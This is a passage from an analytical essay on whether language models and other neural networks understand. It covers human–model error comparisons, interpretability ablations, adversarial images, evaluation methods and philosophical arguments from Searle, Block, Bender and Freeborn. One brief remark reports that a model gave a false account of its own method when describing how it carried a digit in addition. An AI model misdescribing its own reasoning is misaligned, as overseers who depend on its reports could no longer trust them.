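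These results undermine the argument that a model doesn't really reason if changing "coffee" to "stew" makes it fail. The same argument would imply that people don't really reason either. A critic who rejects that conclusion about people needs other evidence against the model.

But shared errors don't show that the model understands, or that it reaches its answers as people do. Language models learn from human writing, so they could pick up the associations behind our mistakes without sharing anything else with us. Word frequency alone doesn't explain the match, because the models still helped predict people's answers after the researchers accounted for how common each three-word sequence was and how probable the text was according to GPT-2, a much weaker model.

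### Edits to the models

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the models for the cause of the human-like pattern. They examined attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from one word to another. They wrote six variants of each problem. Three changed an irrelevant detail, such as "painting" to "mountain", and three changed a detail that reversed the answer, such as "north" to "south".

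The researchers copied each attention head's activity on a variant of a problem into the model while it processed the original, and measured how far the model's answer shifted. A head is content-sensitive if the irrelevant changes shift the answer more, and abstraction-sensitive if the relevant ones do. The models had heads of both kinds.

The researchers then switched off heads in Gemma. Losing even a few content-sensitive heads made its answers less like people's. Losing abstraction-sensitive heads had a smaller effect than losing heads chosen at random. The result also held when they combined the 15 best models in the study.

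They conclude that people and language models both rely heavily on pattern matching when they reason about everyday situations. They mean that both respond to the whole situation, including details that a purely abstract rule would ignore. They don't regard this as a defect, because everyday problems are open-ended and a reasoner who ignored the details would often do worse. They allow that both may also have abstract world models, but argue that these don't produce most of the answers in this test.

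The edits are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. The content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can spread to all later layers, and the researchers didn't choose the random heads from the same layers. Switching off content-sensitive heads also lowered the models' accuracy more than switching off random ones, so it may simply have done more damage. The researchers edited only the models, so their conclusion about human reasoning rests on the similarity between the models' answers and people's. The highest-scoring models answered less like people because they avoided many human mistakes.

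### Competence and performance

Uneven answers can also occur when a person or a model has the right abstract knowledge but expresses it only some of the time. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the knowledge a system has, from performance, what it does when someone tests it. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics, and *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies it to language models.

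Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of an English speaker who knows the past tense of "swim" but says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake. Infants who drop their favourite toys may likewise understand gravity but have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which some objects floated without support, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

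The distinction can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that may only be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with human children and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, even though signing didn't require him to speak.

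Studdiford and Lupyan reply to this explanation that the errors in their study are consistent and predictable, so we can't dismiss them as lapses. I don't think consistency rules out lapses. As Firestone points out, people struggle with long nested sentences because their memory is limited, not because they don't know the grammar. Most of us would stumble every time over "the cat that the dog that the boy fed chased ran away". Studdiford and Lupyan themselves observe that someone who puts the painting in the south can step back and see the mistake.

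The appeal to competence can become an excuse for any failure, though, unless there is separate evidence of the knowledge. Firestone recommends changing the test to remove the suspected obstacle and seeing whether the failure goes away. He describes three ways to do this:

- **Limit the machine as people are limited.** For example, researchers can blur a network's input as the human eye would.
- **Limit people as the machine is limited.** Some networks confidently label a pattern of stripes "crossword puzzle", but they can't answer "stripes" because it isn't in their list of categories. When people also had to choose from the network's categories, they tended to choose the same label more often than chance.
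- **Fit the task to each of them.** People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but below a certain size their accuracy drops suddenly. Networks at first seemed to get worse only gradually. But researchers had chosen the patches to suit people, and with patches chosen to suit networks, the networks showed the same sudden drop.

Firestone's example of a difference that none of the three remedies seemed likely to remove is judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine convolutional networks did barely better than chance at this task, which people find trivial. Even this difference may be less general among neural networks than it appeared. The researchers who tested the networks had blamed their lack of feedback connections, which run from later layers back to earlier ones. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception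 in humans and machines*, found that feedback may not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks of this kind.

### Missing the same pictures

In vision research, a common way to compare errors is error consistency, which measures how far two observers get the same items wrong, beyond what we would expect by chance. If their accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$, and they err independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

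$$c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

of the items. If the actual share is $c_{\text{obs}}$, their error consistency is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose a person and a network each recognise 80 of 100 pictures. By chance, they should agree (both right or both wrong) on 68 pictures. If they miss the same 20 pictures, κ is 1. If only ten of their misses coincide, they agree on 80 pictures and κ is 0.38. If four coincide, as chance predicts, κ is 0.

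Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, used this measure in a study of Gestalt grouping, the way people see separate parts as a whole. One of their four tasks was to recognise objects from filled-in silhouettes. Of 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those matched people's errors as closely as people matched one another's, with Claude Opus 4.6 the closest. The other 30 typically reached about 78% of the human level of agreement. With only 80 silhouettes, an accurate model makes few errors to compare, so the agreement scores for individual models are uncertain.

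The models ranked quite differently on the other tasks. Those that grouped colours most like people were often only average at matching how people group objects, so we can't describe a model as human-like in general.

High accuracy can also limit error consistency. A network that never makes a mistake agrees with our 80% observer only on the 80 pictures that the person gets right, as chance predicts, so its κ is 0. If the network is right on 95 pictures, κ can't exceed 0.35, even if the person also misses the other five. The four models scored high despite above-human accuracy, but a low score for a very accurate model may only mean that it avoids the mistakes people make.

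Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a simple cause for much of the remaining difference. They used a benchmark of distorted pictures that people had seen for only 0.2 seconds. Without retraining a large version of CLIP, they blurred the pictures before giving them to it. (A low-pass filter is a blur that removes fine detail.)

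| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, sharp pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| CLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| People, sharp pictures | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |

The likely reason is that human vision also loses fine detail, in the eye and the first stages of visual processing, especially when a picture appears only briefly. The researchers had chosen the amount of blur that worked best, which might have inflated the result, but a filter based on earlier measurements of human vision did almost as well, at 0.365. An image generator called Imagen had previously come closest to people, with 0.31, and researchers had credited its training to generate pictures. Wolff and colleagues think it scored well mainly because it shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels.

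This is Firestone's first remedy, and it removed more than half of the gap between CLIP and people. Part of the improvement may have come from CLIP's accuracy falling to the human level, which raised the highest κ it could reach. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) grouped the pictures in the same benchmark by how difficult people found them, and no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

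Different errors show that a network and a person differ in some way, but not that the network understands less. In *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness*, Kubota and Fukiage (2025) asked people to estimate distances in 1,306 photographs of streets and rooms, and compared their errors with those of 69 networks. People's errors were strongly correlated with one another (0.94 for streets and 0.96 for rooms). The most accurate networks were not the ones whose errors most resembled people's. It would be odd to count that against them, since a more human-like network here is one that misjudges distances in the same way people do.

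### Adversarial images and human observers

Adversarial examples seem to be the clearest case of an error people don't make. A person who sees the altered panda still calls it a panda. But Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that adversarial images can influence people who see them only briefly.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested this in more detail. In their first experiment, 38 people briefly saw a picture, followed by a burst of visual noise, and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The researchers had added a pattern to the pictures designed to make several networks choose the wrong category. For comparison, they added the same pattern upside down, which hardly affects the networks.

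People made more errors with the pattern the right way up, by 4 to 9 percentage points. The effect size (the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread) was 0.66, which psychologists would call medium to large. But the changes, up to 32 brightness steps out of 255, were large for adversarial examples and may have covered up useful parts of the picture. People with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs still made more errors with the adversarial pattern, 13.5% compared with 8.9%.

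Later experiments avoided this problem with smaller changes and no time limit. People saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and had to choose the more cat-like one. They chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance. When they were asked which version looked more like a truck, their preference shifted to the other one, so they weren't just choosing the more distorted picture.

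The effect appeared even with changes of two brightness steps, but it was very small. People chose as the networks would on 52% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. A network that the researchers hadn't used to make the pictures matched those networks' choices on 85.3% of trials. Across the three experiments of this kind, the effect sizes for two-step changes ranged from 0.18 to 0.20.

So people are at least slightly sensitive to these patterns, which fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that the patterns can contain real information about the categories. But the patterns reverse a network's answer and barely affect a person's, and critics object to that difference. Veerabadran and colleagues also consider it substantial, and suggest causes such as the networks' narrower experience and their training on classification alone.

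The evidence is more mixed for pictures that look like noise or abstract patterns to begin with. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can reliably anticipate which label a network will give such pictures. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that this agreement was weak and varied a lot between people and pictures. It dropped to near chance when the researchers controlled for superficial clues such as colour and for which labels people could choose from. A person who picks "crossword puzzle" over "bagel" and "starfish" for a striped pattern may just be making a good guess.

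### Lessons from a horse and from infants

Melanie Mitchell thinks AI researchers should borrow methods from people who study infants and animals. She published six principles for doing so in *AI Magazine* in 2026 and discussed them with Quanta Magazine in August. They include designing controls to rule out other explanations, varying the test, looking for the mechanism behind an answer, and studying failures as well as successes.

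Her best-known example, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, is Clever Hans, a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. People suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans gave right answers when the trainer was away, and an official inquiry in 1904 declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the test and found that Hans failed if he couldn't see the questioner's face or if the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been watching for slight, unintended changes in the questioner's expression that told him when to stop.

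The horse Clever Hans gave the same answers as someone who could add, so giving the same answers doesn't prove the same ability. Pfungst's controls worked because they removed the horse's cue and left the arithmetic unchanged. The mirrored arguments that BERT failed on likewise removed a cue without changing the task.

Psychologists apply the same suspicion to infants. In 2007 researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the pushing scenes, infants preferred the puppet that pushed. The original researchers disputed this, and in 2024 a study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell complains that AI research rarely goes through such rounds of challenge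 and reply.

Comparisons with people can also show that models make errors that people don't. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models analogies such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *pqrs* change to?", and then repeated the test with a made-up alphabet in a different order. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse. Because Mitchell and Lewis checked that people don't share the error, it is much better evidence of a difference than an error that nobody has tested people on.

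Mitchell's group also examined the rules behind correct answers in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). They gave people and three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) puzzles that required working out how one coloured grid turns into another, and asked for both the new grid and the rule. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In the remaining cases, the models' rules were wrong or fitted the examples by accident. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Gemini based its rule on properties of the numbers that stood for the colours.

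A model can give a false account of its own method, as Claude did when it described carrying the 1. Mitchell replies that the models' stated rules almost always matched the grids they produced, whether the grids were right or wrong. That match doesn't show that the models used the rules to make the grids.

The models did badly when they received the puzzles as pictures instead of numbers, but scoring only their grids would have underestimated them. They sometimes stated the intended rule and still drew the wrong grid because they misjudged how many rows and columns it had.

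## Philosophical arguments about what understanding requires

Even if we knew exactly why Gemini got one grid right and another wrong, we couldn't say whether it understood the puzzles without deciding what understanding requires. Philosophers were arguing about this decades before language models existed. Some of their arguments would rule out understanding in any computer, while others concern only systems that learn from text.

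### Searle's Chinese room

The best-known argument comes from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980). A person who knows English but no Chinese sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person matches the shapes of the symbols against the rulebook and passes out other symbols, which are excellent answers. The room seems to the people outside to contain a Chinese speaker, but the person inside sees the writing as what Searle calls "just so many meaningless squiggles".

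The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A computer running a program manipulates symbols by rules that refer only to their form.
2. The person in the room does the same, and understands no Chinese.
3. So running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle meant to show conclusively that digital computers can't understand language or think, now or in the future. His immediate target was programs that Roger Schank and colleagues had written at Yale, but he wrote that the argument applies to "any Turing-machine simulation of human mental phenomena". That includes image classifiers and protein models as well as language models. The argument doesn't depend on curve fitting, so it applies equally to a program written by hand around one of Pearl's causal models. If Searle is right,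 no test result could show that any of these programs understands.

Searle held that the brain produces understanding through its causal powers, and that an artificial mind would have to duplicate those powers, not just run a program. He didn't think that only living things could have these powers, and he left it to science to find out what they are.

The most common reply is that the person is only one part of the system. A single brain cell doesn't understand Chinese either, so we should ask whether the whole room does, including the rulebook and the symbols. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and do all the work mentally. The person would then contain the whole system but, he argued, still wouldn't understand Chinese.

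This answer assumes that people would know if a process they were carrying out involved understanding, which real networks give us a reason to doubt. When Anthropic's researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in Claude's internal activity, its answer about the number of legs changed from 8 to 6. Someone calculating Claude's activity with pencil and paper could make the same change to the numbers and get the same result without knowing that the calculation had anything to do with animals. So the person's ignorance is poor evidence about what the process represents.

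Intuition is also unreliable here because most of us have no idea what to expect of a calculation this large. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token, so a person doing one per second would take about 500 years.

Searle could accept all this and still object that the numbers stand for a spider only to the researchers who interpret them. The Chinese room then becomes an argument about where meaning comes from, and replies to it depend on a theory of meaning.

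### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that behaviour alone can't settle whether a system is intelligent. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour and store them all in a machine. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass any one-hour test. But all the intelligence in its answers came from the programmers, and Block thought the machine itself had no more than a toaster.

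Block concluded that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and yet differ in intelligence, because they process information differently. He called this view psychologism.

Nobody could build Block's machine. If each of 50 turns allowed 100 sensible remarks, the programmers would need to write 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't affect Block's argument, which requires only that the machine is conceivable, but it means critics can't use the argument to show that language models are lookup machines. A model that can store about 29 billion bits has to produce most of its conversation by some means other than lookup.

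*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processing. For instance, if the programmers finished their list last year, it would contain many sensible remarks about this morning's weather, but the machine would have no way to choose the true one. On this view, a sufficiently varied test could identify a lookup machine without anyone inspecting its internal processing.

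Block's argument applies to every kind of network. If understanding depends on how a system processes information, then neither a perfect score nor a wrong answer about kiwis is enough to show whether the system understands. We also have to look at how it reached its answer.

### An octopus on the telegraph cable

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published an argument aimed specifically at language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how each person will reply to the other.

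The octopus cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk well enough. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, and Bender and Koller argue that it could not work out a useful answer.

They distinguish form, such as marks on paper or pulses in a cable, from meaning. Meaning is a relation between the set *E* of expressions and the set *I* of things that speakers intend to communicate:

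$$M\subseteq E\times I.$$

Bender and Koller take understanding an expression to mean recovering the intention behind it. A system trained on text alone sees only expressions, they argue, so it has nothing from which to learn how expressions pair with intentions. In her lecture slides, Bender adds that babies learn language through interaction, and that hearing it on television or radio isn't enough.

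Bender and Koller's argument is much narrower than Searle's. An image classifier learns from photographs, and a vision-language model learns from photographs with captions, so both receive something besides linguistic form. Bender and Koller allowed that such data could help a system learn meaning.

The story of the bear has turned out to be a poor prediction of how language models behave. The octopus overheard only two people, while a language model trains on trillions of tokens, including much about bears and sticks. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, Keyon Vafa, whose tests of the taxi network found an impossible map of Manhattan, gives the example of balancing a marble, a beach ball, a stove pot and some grass on top of one another. Language models put them in the right order, although the question was presumably not in their training data.

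Bender and Koller's supporters can reply that the model produced only a useful sequence of words, and that the reader supplies the meaning. This reply is consistent, but it requires them to give up the prediction that the octopus will fail. Their argument then depends entirely on the claim that meaning is a relation to something outside language that text can't convey.

### Meaning from relations and from causes

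One can deny that claim by holding that a word gets much of its meaning from its relations to other words and concepts. For example, we learn what "Tuesday" means by learning that it comes after Monday and before Wednesday, and that seven such days make a week, rather than by having someone point at one. Philosophers call this view conceptual role semantics, and Block (1986) defended a version of it in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*. On this view, a system trained on text could learn a lot of meaning, since text is full of such relations.

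The same relations can fit more than one subject. Othello-GPT has an accurate internal board, but that board could equally well represent a game in which 64 people in a hall swap red and blue hats by the same rules. We know that the model's symbols stand for squares because the researchers chose the code. This ambiguity hardly matters for a word like "prime", where the relations may be all there is to know. It matters more for "bear", because nothing in a network of relations seems to connect the word to actual bears.

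Causal accounts explain representation by a causal connection to the thing represented. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. Most people would deny that the ant had drawn Churchill, because it had no connection with him. A language model is connected to him indirectly, because people met Churchill and wrote about him, and training adjusted the model's parameters based on what they wrote. If Churchill had been famous for a beard instead of cigars, the books would have been different and so would the model's answers. The connection is also indirect for most people alive today, who know about Churchill only through other people's words and pictures.

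Freeborn describes two accounts of this kind. On the first, an internal state is about bears if it depends on facts about bears in a stable way and the system uses that dependence. On the second, a state is about whatever evolution, learning or training selected it to track. If training selected a language model's state because it helped predict the next token, then on the second account the state might be about the word "bear" and not the animal. But companies also train their models on other tasks, such as writing programs that run or getting calculations right, and success at these depends on more than the wording of a text.

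A critic can also reply that readers who learn about Churchill from books have already met people and smelled smoke, while a language model has no such first-hand knowledge. The philosopher Cheryl Chen takes a similar view in the Harvard Gazette, where she says that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not". We assume that someone who says "It's raining" has felt rain and perhaps regretted leaving an umbrella at home. Her objection needn't apply to every neural network, since one that controls a robot is in much closer contact with the world. It's unclear how much contact would be enough, since a person who has never seen the sea can understand quite a lot about tides.

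### The stochastic parrot

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Most of the paper is about whether language models have become too big, their environmental and financial costs, and the difficulty of knowing what is in their training data, rather than about understanding. Bender's (2025) summary of the paper includes a list of risks, the last of which is that synthetic text can mislead people.

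Bender and colleagues use the parrot to explain that danger. They describe a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. They write that its text is produced without any intention to communicate and isn't based on a model of the world or of what the reader is thinking. Readers see intentions in the text because they are used to reading text by people who had intentions.

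Salvaggio (2026), an artist and writer, goes through the passage line by line and treats these as three separate claims, which need separate answers.

- **Intent.** Bender and colleagues argued that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio points out that the internet is full of people doing exactly that, but thinks that the data preserve only the form of their messages and not the intention behind them.
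- **A model of the world.** Salvaggio defends this claim by arguing that a language model refers to how we speak and not to the world. Even a model that can look up whether a train has left is only responding to more text, such as a timetable.
- **A model of the reader.** Salvaggio finds this claim the hardest to accept, because companies use people's ratings to adjust a model's answers to an imagined reader.

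Experiments can test the second claim most directly. The Othello network had access only to lists of moves, yet it built a representation of the board and used it. So training on sequences of symbols can produce a model of whatever underlies them, at least in a small domain. One could still defend the 2021 sentence by giving "grounded" a stricter meaning, such as direct contact with the world, but that repeats the octopus argument.

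People have since applied the phrase to AI in general. In 2026 Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell each published a clarification, Bender's titled "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions" and Mitchell's titled "No, AI is not a Stochastic Parrot".

*Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) gives a reason not to apply the phrase "stochastic parrot" to all neural networks. Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People use the term for language models, but also for programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech and recommend films, which engineers built separately for different purposes. The 2021 description is of a language model producing text, so it doesn't support the claim that neural networks in general can't understand. It doesn't apply to AlphaFold 3, for example, even though that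 model may put a drug molecule in an impossible position.

### Understanding as an ability

Freeborn instead asks what we credit people with when we say they understand something. Many philosophers now think of understanding as an ability, such as being able to predict how a thing will behave or what would happen if it changed. Abilities come in degrees, and people often can't put them into words. A physicist who catches a ball doesn't solve Newton's equations first, and chess grandmasters rely on recognising patterns they can't fully describe.

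On Freeborn's account, a system understands a property of some target to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable "bridge principles" connect the model to the target.
4. The system can use the model to derive at least approximate predictions about the property.

Freeborn tests for memorising partly by description length and partly by robustness. If a change π to a situation ω makes no difference to the property, the system's prediction should stay about the same:

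$$\hat p(\omega)\approx\hat p(\pi(\omega)).$$

The remark about small kiwis is a change of this kind, and the 2024 models that subtracted them failed the test.

Bridge principles are the fixed steps that turn facts about the world into a system's inputs, and its outputs into claims about the world. Freeborn illustrates them with a fictional machine at the court of Emperor Rudolf II. To simulate it, he trained two systems on a small set of Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. Each took a date, as a number of days since the first observation, and predicted where Mars would appear in the sky. Converting dates to days is a bridge principle, and so is the rule that the two output numbers are a longitude and a latitude. These steps must be in place before anyone uses the system and must run automatically. Otherwise an outsider could make almost anything count as understanding by choosing a clever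 interpretation afterwards.

The first system fitted one curve to the longitudes and another to the latitudes. The second had to account for the observations with an elliptical orbit, which training adjusted. It found an eccentricity of 0.096 (a circle has 0) and a period of 687.05 days. The modern values are about 0.093 and 687 days. Both systems track real regularities, but we can learn about the orbit only from the second. Freeborn admits that he gave the second system a lot of help by building in Kepler's main assumptions.

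The two systems differ much as Brahe, who interpolated between his records, differed from Kepler, who used an ellipse. Freeborn considers Brahe's understanding very limited, Kepler's greater, and that of Newton, who explained the ellipse by an inverse-square force, greater still. Carl Friedrich Gauss went further by showing why a field that spreads evenly from a point in three dimensions should weaken in that way. At a distance *r*, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*r*², so its strength falls in proportion to 1/*r*². All four had a partial understanding.

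The account is useful because it specifies what evidence would count, but Freeborn's simplest example reveals a difficulty. He trained a network with 4,481 parameters on values at 262,144 points in and around a doughnut shape. The surface it learned had exactly one hole, although its training included no explicit information about holes, and Freeborn concludes that the system understands this property. But a separate procedure drew the surface and counted the hole. Freeborn describes this procedure in one place as part of the system and in another as the investigator's tool. If it is only a tool, the system doesn't meet the fourth condition. The same procedure would also have found one hole in a plain table of the training values, so the real evidence against memorising is that the network is much smaller than the table.

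Freeborn doesn't refute Searle either. He assumes that physical systems can have states that are about things, and that stable tracking and use are enough to make a state about something. He presents his definition as a proposal, not as an analysis of what people ordinarily mean by "understand".

### The Fractured Understanding Hypothesis

Freeborn compares networks with an ideal of scientific understanding in which a few explicit principles explain many different facts, as Newton's laws explain the motion of both cannonballs and planets. According to his Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, deep learning systems often understand things, but usually through a patchwork of local regularities that falls well short of this ideal.

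He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if evidence for one part gives no support to the others. The modular-addition network was like this before it grokked. It had stored each sum separately, so getting one right gave no reason to expect it to get the next right. Afterwards, it used the same waves to produce every answer, so success on some sums was evidence that it would get the rest right.

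Freeborn gives three reasons to expect patchworks. A large network can express them easily. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it tends to find partial solutions first. And once a patchwork makes few errors on the training data, further training is unlikely to replace it. Modular addition was an exception because a simple solution existed and weight decay kept pushing the network towards it.

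This would explain why a model can do well on hard problems and fail easy ones, since two questions that look alike may be handled by different patches. But the hypothesis is hard to refute, because Freeborn says only that fractured understanding is common, so a network with a unified method counts as an exception. It is also easy to mistake another problem for a patchwork, as with the taxi network's impossible streets.

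Freeborn also thinks language models need separate treatment. He argues that we should first ask whether they understand language, and only then whether doing so gives them an understanding of the world. His examples come from geometry, astronomy, arithmetic and Othello, where the target is much clearer. He adds that most human understanding is probably patchy too.

### A computer made of dominoes

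A network with an accurate world model might still lack something that people have. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue this in *Beyond World Models*, using a thought experiment by Douglas Hofstadter. Someone arranges spring-loaded dominoes, which stand up again after they fall, into a computer that tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, an operator puts 641 dominoes in the input row and tips the first one. The dominoes fall along one path, the "divisor stretch", if the machine finds a divisor, and along another if it finds none.

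Suppose we ask why a domino in the divisor stretch never falls. A system that tracks every domino can correctly answer that the one before it never fell, and so on back to the start. A person who knows what the machine is for can answer that 641 is prime. Primality also explains why the same thing happens with 643, and in a machine made of transistors. Gupta and Pruthi argue that no amount of tracking dominoes would provide this explanation.

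An obvious reply is that "641 is prime" could be one of the states a world model represents. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if anything can be a state, no failure could count against the theory, and the states would contain the understanding the theory was supposed to explain.

This complaint is fair when someone adds the states afterwards, but researchers can also name a state in advance and test for it. They could train a network to predict which dominoes will fall, look for a direction in its activity that means "prime", and reverse it. If the network then predicted that the divisor stretch would fall, it would be using the abstract property. If its prediction didn't change, the claim would be false for that network.

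This reply doesn't refute Gupta and Pruthi's main point, because finding the dominoes in a network's activity wouldn't show that primality is there too. Likewise, Othello-GPT's internal board doesn't show that the network knows why corners are valuable, which is that an opponent can never trap a disc there. Their argument applies whenever people credit a network with understanding because it has a world model. They claim only that a world model isn't enough to show that an AI system understands, not that AI systems can't understand.

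### Understanding and conscious experience

Many people who deny that a machine understands seem to mean that it has no experiences, which is a different claim. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that people judge minds along at least two dimensions, agency (such as planning and communicating) and experience (such as pain and hunger). Crediting a system with agency doesn't commit anyone to crediting it with experience.

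Some philosophers and scientists think that understanding requires consciousness. Searle later argued that a mental state can be about something only if it could in principle become conscious. The physicist Roger Penrose argued in the 1990s that understanding requires awareness and that no computation can produce awareness. Either view would rule out understanding in every unconscious network, however good its model of the world.

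Masley (2026) argues the opposite in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*. He uses Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what it feels like to be someone, and access consciousness, which is information being available to many parts of a mind at once. Masley argues that thinking and understanding mostly require neither, and that where they do require consciousness, it is access consciousness, which current models can have. He doesn't claim that the models feel anything.

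Ordinary cases give some support to separating understanding from consciousness. A mathematician in dreamless sleep still understands algebra, and a newborn baby presumably feels pain without understanding much. Searle could accept that the sleeping mathematician understands algebra, because that knowledge can become conscious in the morning. But he needs an argument that a state that could never become conscious can't be about anything, and the Chinese room alone doesn't provide one.

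Fluent language makes the two especially hard to tell apart. In the 1960s, people attributed understanding and sympathy to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that this impression soon disappears with ELIZA but persists with modern language models. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend avoiding mental vocabulary altogether and describing systems by what people build and use them to do. Masley thinks such descriptions can also mislead if they imply that a system lacks abilities it has. He points out that we say a forklift lifts things, though only people and animals used to do that.

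Freeborn's four conditions for understanding do not include experience, so proof that Claude feels nothing would give him no reason to change his view of what networks understand. Penrose would take the same proof as showing that Claude does not understand, because he thinks understanding requires conscious experience.
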